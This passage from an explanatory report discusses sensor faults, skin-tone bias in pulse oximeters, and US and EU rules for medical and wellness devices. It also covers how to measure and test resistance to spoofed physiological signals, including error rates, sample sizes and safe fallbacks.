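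A falsely low reading can lead the wearer to eat more carbohydrate or skip insulin, either of which raises the actual glucose level. Abbott's November 2025 announcement listed 736 severe events and seven deaths, none of the deaths in the US, as "potentially associated" with the fault. By 7 January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and the same seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These counts do not prove that the sensor caused each injury, and some of the increase may come from people who reported older events after the announcement. In February the FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

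Abbott found the fault in one production line through internal testing. Testing the design before launch could have missed it, and defences against tampering would not have helped because the fault did not involve tampering.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

Some errors occur in every unit of a design but affect some users more than others. One example is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen. Martin, Doidge and colleagues tested five models that the National Health Service in England had supplied for home use during the pandemic (*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, 2026). They compared 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial blood oxygen levels in 903 intensive-care patients, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

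At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This small difference mattered near 94%, because the health service told patients to seek help at or below that reading. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms, but that does not help those whose low oxygen goes unnoticed. In HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), critical-care specialist Thomas Valley said that an ambulance crew might leave a patient at home because of a falsely normal reading.

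The usual measure of accuracy hides the problem. It is the root mean square error:

A_RMS = √( mean of (reading − true level)² ) = √( bias² + spread² )

A hypothetical pulse oximeter might be unbiased on light skin but read 1.5 points too high on average on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points on both. Its root-mean-square error (A_RMS) would be 2.0 points on light skin and 2.5 on dark skin. Both are below the 3% that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recommends, according to the manufacturer Philips (2026). But if the true oxygen saturation is 92% and the errors are normally distributed, the device would show more than 94% in 16% of readings on light skin and 40% on dark skin.

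Philips reports that its new hospital sensor has an A_RMS of 1.6%, and that accuracy varies by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin. If the second figure also refers to A_RMS, there could still be a sizeable bias. One group could have an A_RMS of 1.6% with no bias, while the other has an A_RMS of 2.1% and readings that average about 1.4 points too high. Developers should therefore also publish how often the device misses a low level in each group.

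The ISO standard requires readings from only ten people and does not mention skin tone, according to Martin and colleagues. In its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the FDA proposes at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, but Martin and colleagues object that the criteria would still allow a difference of 1.5 points, the upper end of what they found. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is a second-tier priority for the coming year.

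A large sample is not enough if it includes almost no one from one group. In the systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy*, nine of 18 prospective clinical studies found no inaccuracy related to skin tone, but the largest of those nine had only one patient with dark skin among its 400.

Martin and colleagues' results may not apply exactly to home use, because critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which makes the bias worse. The researchers also did not test hospital-grade oximeters.

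### Security rules for medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features an attacker might exploit. A company that applies to sell one must submit a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after launch, show that it has processes for keeping the device secure and issuing updates, and list the device's software components.

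The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies on how to meet these duties. The guidance is not binding, and it also covers devices that cannot connect to anything. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA issued the current edition, dated 3 February 2026, as a minor or technical update to match new rules on quality management. According to NSF's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance*, the update requires no additional tests. Companies still need a threat model, which sets out who might attack the device, by what route and with what effect on the patient. They then have to test whether their defences work.

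The FDA expects more security work when the risk is higher. A simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls, but the same thermometer needs many more if it is part of a system that automatically controls something critical to safety.

The FDA assesses whether a device protects the authenticity of data, limits access to authorised users, stays available, keeps information confidential and can receive updates quickly. An artificial pulse may not affect any of these, so a company could write a thorough threat model that covers only the network. But the FDA also asks companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is a good reason to include a wearer who fakes a reading, especially if the wearer could gain money or avoid a penalty.

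The FDA issued separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Taylor reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

### Why most stress scores escape review

Most stress scores are not subject to these rules, because the FDA treats stress management as general wellness. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, whether a product counts as general wellness depends mainly on what the company claims it is for.

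| Feature | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Tracks stress and suggests relaxing | Wellness |
| Relates HRV to sleep, stress or recovery | Wellness, if it meets the FDA's conditions |
| Suggests that a professional evaluation may help, without naming a disease | Wellness |
| Claims to help treat an anxiety disorder | Medical device |
| Records and analyses an ECG | Medical device |
| Gives readings for decisions about medication doses | Medical device |

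According to Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), the law excludes wellness software from the definition of a medical device. Other wellness products depend on the FDA's policy of not enforcing its requirements, and the agency could change that policy.

A wellness product must also be low risk, but this test mainly concerns physical harm. It excludes products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use hazardous technology such as lasers. The FDA acknowledges that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but does not regard this as a safety risk if the company makes no medical claims.

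Products that display values like those used in medicine must have evidence that the values are accurate. This requirement clearly covers a blood pressure reading, but it seems not to cover a stress score from 0 to 100, because doctors have no such scale. A maker therefore has less to prove when its number looks less like an established measurement. Even where the requirement applies, Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that the FDA has not made clear what kind of validation it expects.

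There is a reasonable case for this light treatment, because a mistaken suggestion to breathe slowly does little harm, and requiring a clinical trial for every such feature would keep many useful products off the market. The argument fails when somebody uses the score for a more serious purpose, such as a manager deciding who is fit for a night shift. The FDA warns that wellness status does not show that a product is safe or effective.

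Software that supports doctors' decisions can qualify for a different exemption. According to Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood*, using occasional readings, such as a blood pressure taken at an appointment, generally does not disqualify the software, but analysing a continuous stream from a sensor generally does.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU places more weight on where people use a system. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions under the Act, so a system that detects a pilot's fatigue is outside the ban. Stress is harder to classify because it is partly physical and partly emotional. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the exception is narrow, and general monitoring of employees' stress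 does not qualify as a safety measure.

The EU AI Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk, along with AI in many medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with a backup, and take suitable measures against data poisoning and adversarial perturbations.

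Article 15 sets no numerical limits, so a provider has to justify the limits it considers appropriate. It also describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties", which clearly covers a stranger on the network but fits poorly with a wearer who deceives his own monitor. The general duty of robustness might still apply in that case.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Those safety laws still apply in the meantime, but a stress app that is not a medical device does not have to pass any comparable test. The delay does not affect the ban at work and in education.

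### Two error rates for fake bodies

Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's list of security objectives specifies how to measure resistance to an artificial pulse or face. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, written for systems that recognise people, provides a method for presentation attacks. It uses two rates:

APCER = fakes accepted as genuine / all fakes presented

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as fakes / all genuine presentations

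Developers have to report the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) together, because either one is easy to reduce by letting the other rise. A detector that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero and a BPCER of 100%.

A single accuracy figure combines the rate at which a detector accepts fakes with the rate at which it rejects real pulses. The detector for liquid-crystal panels was up to 99.3% accurate. If half of the test signals were fake, this could mean that it accepted 1.4% of fakes and rejected no real pulses, or accepted no fakes and rejected 1.4% of real pulses. The first detector would let some attackers through, while the second would inconvenience some honest users.

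The standard also requires a separate APCER for each kind of fake. If a driver monitor rejects all 900 photographs in a test but accepts 60 of 100 moulded heads, the combined rate is only 6%, but a driver who knows about the weakness can use a moulded head and succeed 60% of the time.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark and does not cover radio interference or data altered after measurement. Developers could still report the standard's two error rates for those attacks.

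### What no successes in 300 attempts proves

A company may report that nobody fooled its sensor in testing. How reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time follows from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the true success rate could still be about 1% after 300 failed attacks. At that rate, an attacker who can keep trying has an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. To show that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%, the company would need 3,000 attacks without a success.

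The attempts also have to be independent. If ten people each try 30 times, and success depends entirely on whose pulse they are copying, the test contains only ten independent results. The true rate could then be as high as 26%. Testing more people would help much more than repeating the attack on the same ones.

To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm a day, a hospital would need about three days of monitoring without any. Three days with one calm patient would not be enough, because other patients move more or have unusual heart rhythms.

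The rule holds only if future attempts resemble those in the test, but a real attacker can look for a method that the test did not include.

### A sequence of tests

A developer can arrange the tests so that each stage adds a difficulty that the earlier ones left out.

| Stage | What to test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor accuracy | Readings against a trusted instrument, for each skin tone and activity | Missed and false readings in each group |
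| New people | People whose data played no part in training | Results for each person, including the worst |
| Daily life | Weeks of normal wear, including illness and poor sleep | False alerts per person per day |
| Faults | Loose straps, lost data and badly made sensors | Share of faults noticed, and the system's response |
| Informed attack | Attackers who know the defence and can practise | APCER for each kind of fake, with BPCER |
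| Monitoring in use | Complaints, returned devices and samples from production | Harm reported, and time taken to correct it |

Accuracy testing comes first because no later stage can make up for a sensor that misreads some users. Skin tone and activity need testing in combination, since a sensor that works on dark skin at rest and on light skin during a run may still fail on dark skin during a run. Six skin tones and five activities make 30 combinations. If ten people are tested in each, a combination with no failures could still have a true failure rate of 26%.

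The next two stages address the drop in accuracy that stress detectors showed with new people and outside the laboratory. A trial of a medical monitor can run without affecting treatment. In the oximeter study, a separate device guided each patient's care and nobody acted on the readings under test.

The developer should test for faults in a separate stage because faults will be far more common than attacks. The developer should check that the system recognises a slipped sensor as a fault and not as an attack or an emergency.

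Testers who play the attacker should have everything a determined buyer could obtain, including the product, a description of its defences and plenty of time. In one study, a defence for ECG classifiers helped only against attackers who did not know about it. Ideally, the testers would not work for the developer, who benefits if their attacks fail.

Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product. A new production line can introduce a sensor fault, and a software update can change the model or remove a defence, so the developer has to repeat the affected tests after each change.

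The full sequence would be excessive for an app that suggests a walk, but it is easier to justify for a system that controls insulin delivery or decides whether a hospital alarm sounds.

### When a reading cannot be trusted

Testing will not catch every error, so the system also needs a safe response to a doubtful reading. Abbott and the FDA tell people to use a blood glucose meter when their glucose sensor's reading does not match their symptoms or expectations. The meter is a good fallback because it measures blood directly, so a fault in the sensor does not affect it.

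It fails if nobody notices the mismatch. The FDA describes the Libre 3 sensors as a replacement for blood tests in most treatment decisions for people aged four and over, so many wearers will have no recent blood test for comparison. A young child may not recognise the symptoms, and a sleeping adult will not feel them. A better system would prompt the wearer to take a blood test after an unexpected fall in the readings, before recommending any change in treatment.

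The right fallback depends on what happens if the system does nothing. A stress app can simply show no score. An insulin pump cannot stop, because the wearer still needs insulin, but it could return to a dose that a doctor set in advance. A bedside monitor whose sensors disagree should alert a nurse.

For pulse oximeters, Martin and colleagues recommend giving more weight to trends and other clinical information than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. A trend cancels out a constant error, but all five devices read too low at high oxygen levels and too high at low ones, so a real fall looks smaller than it is. A nurse who watches the trend could still underestimate how quickly a patient is getting worse, and may need a blood sample to check.

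Developers must also consider that an attacker might trigger the fallback deliberately. Radio interference that makes a monitor reject its sensor readings could keep nurses checking patients bed by bed all night. The danger is greater if the fallback removes a protection, as in the implant design that unlocks when the ECG goes flat.
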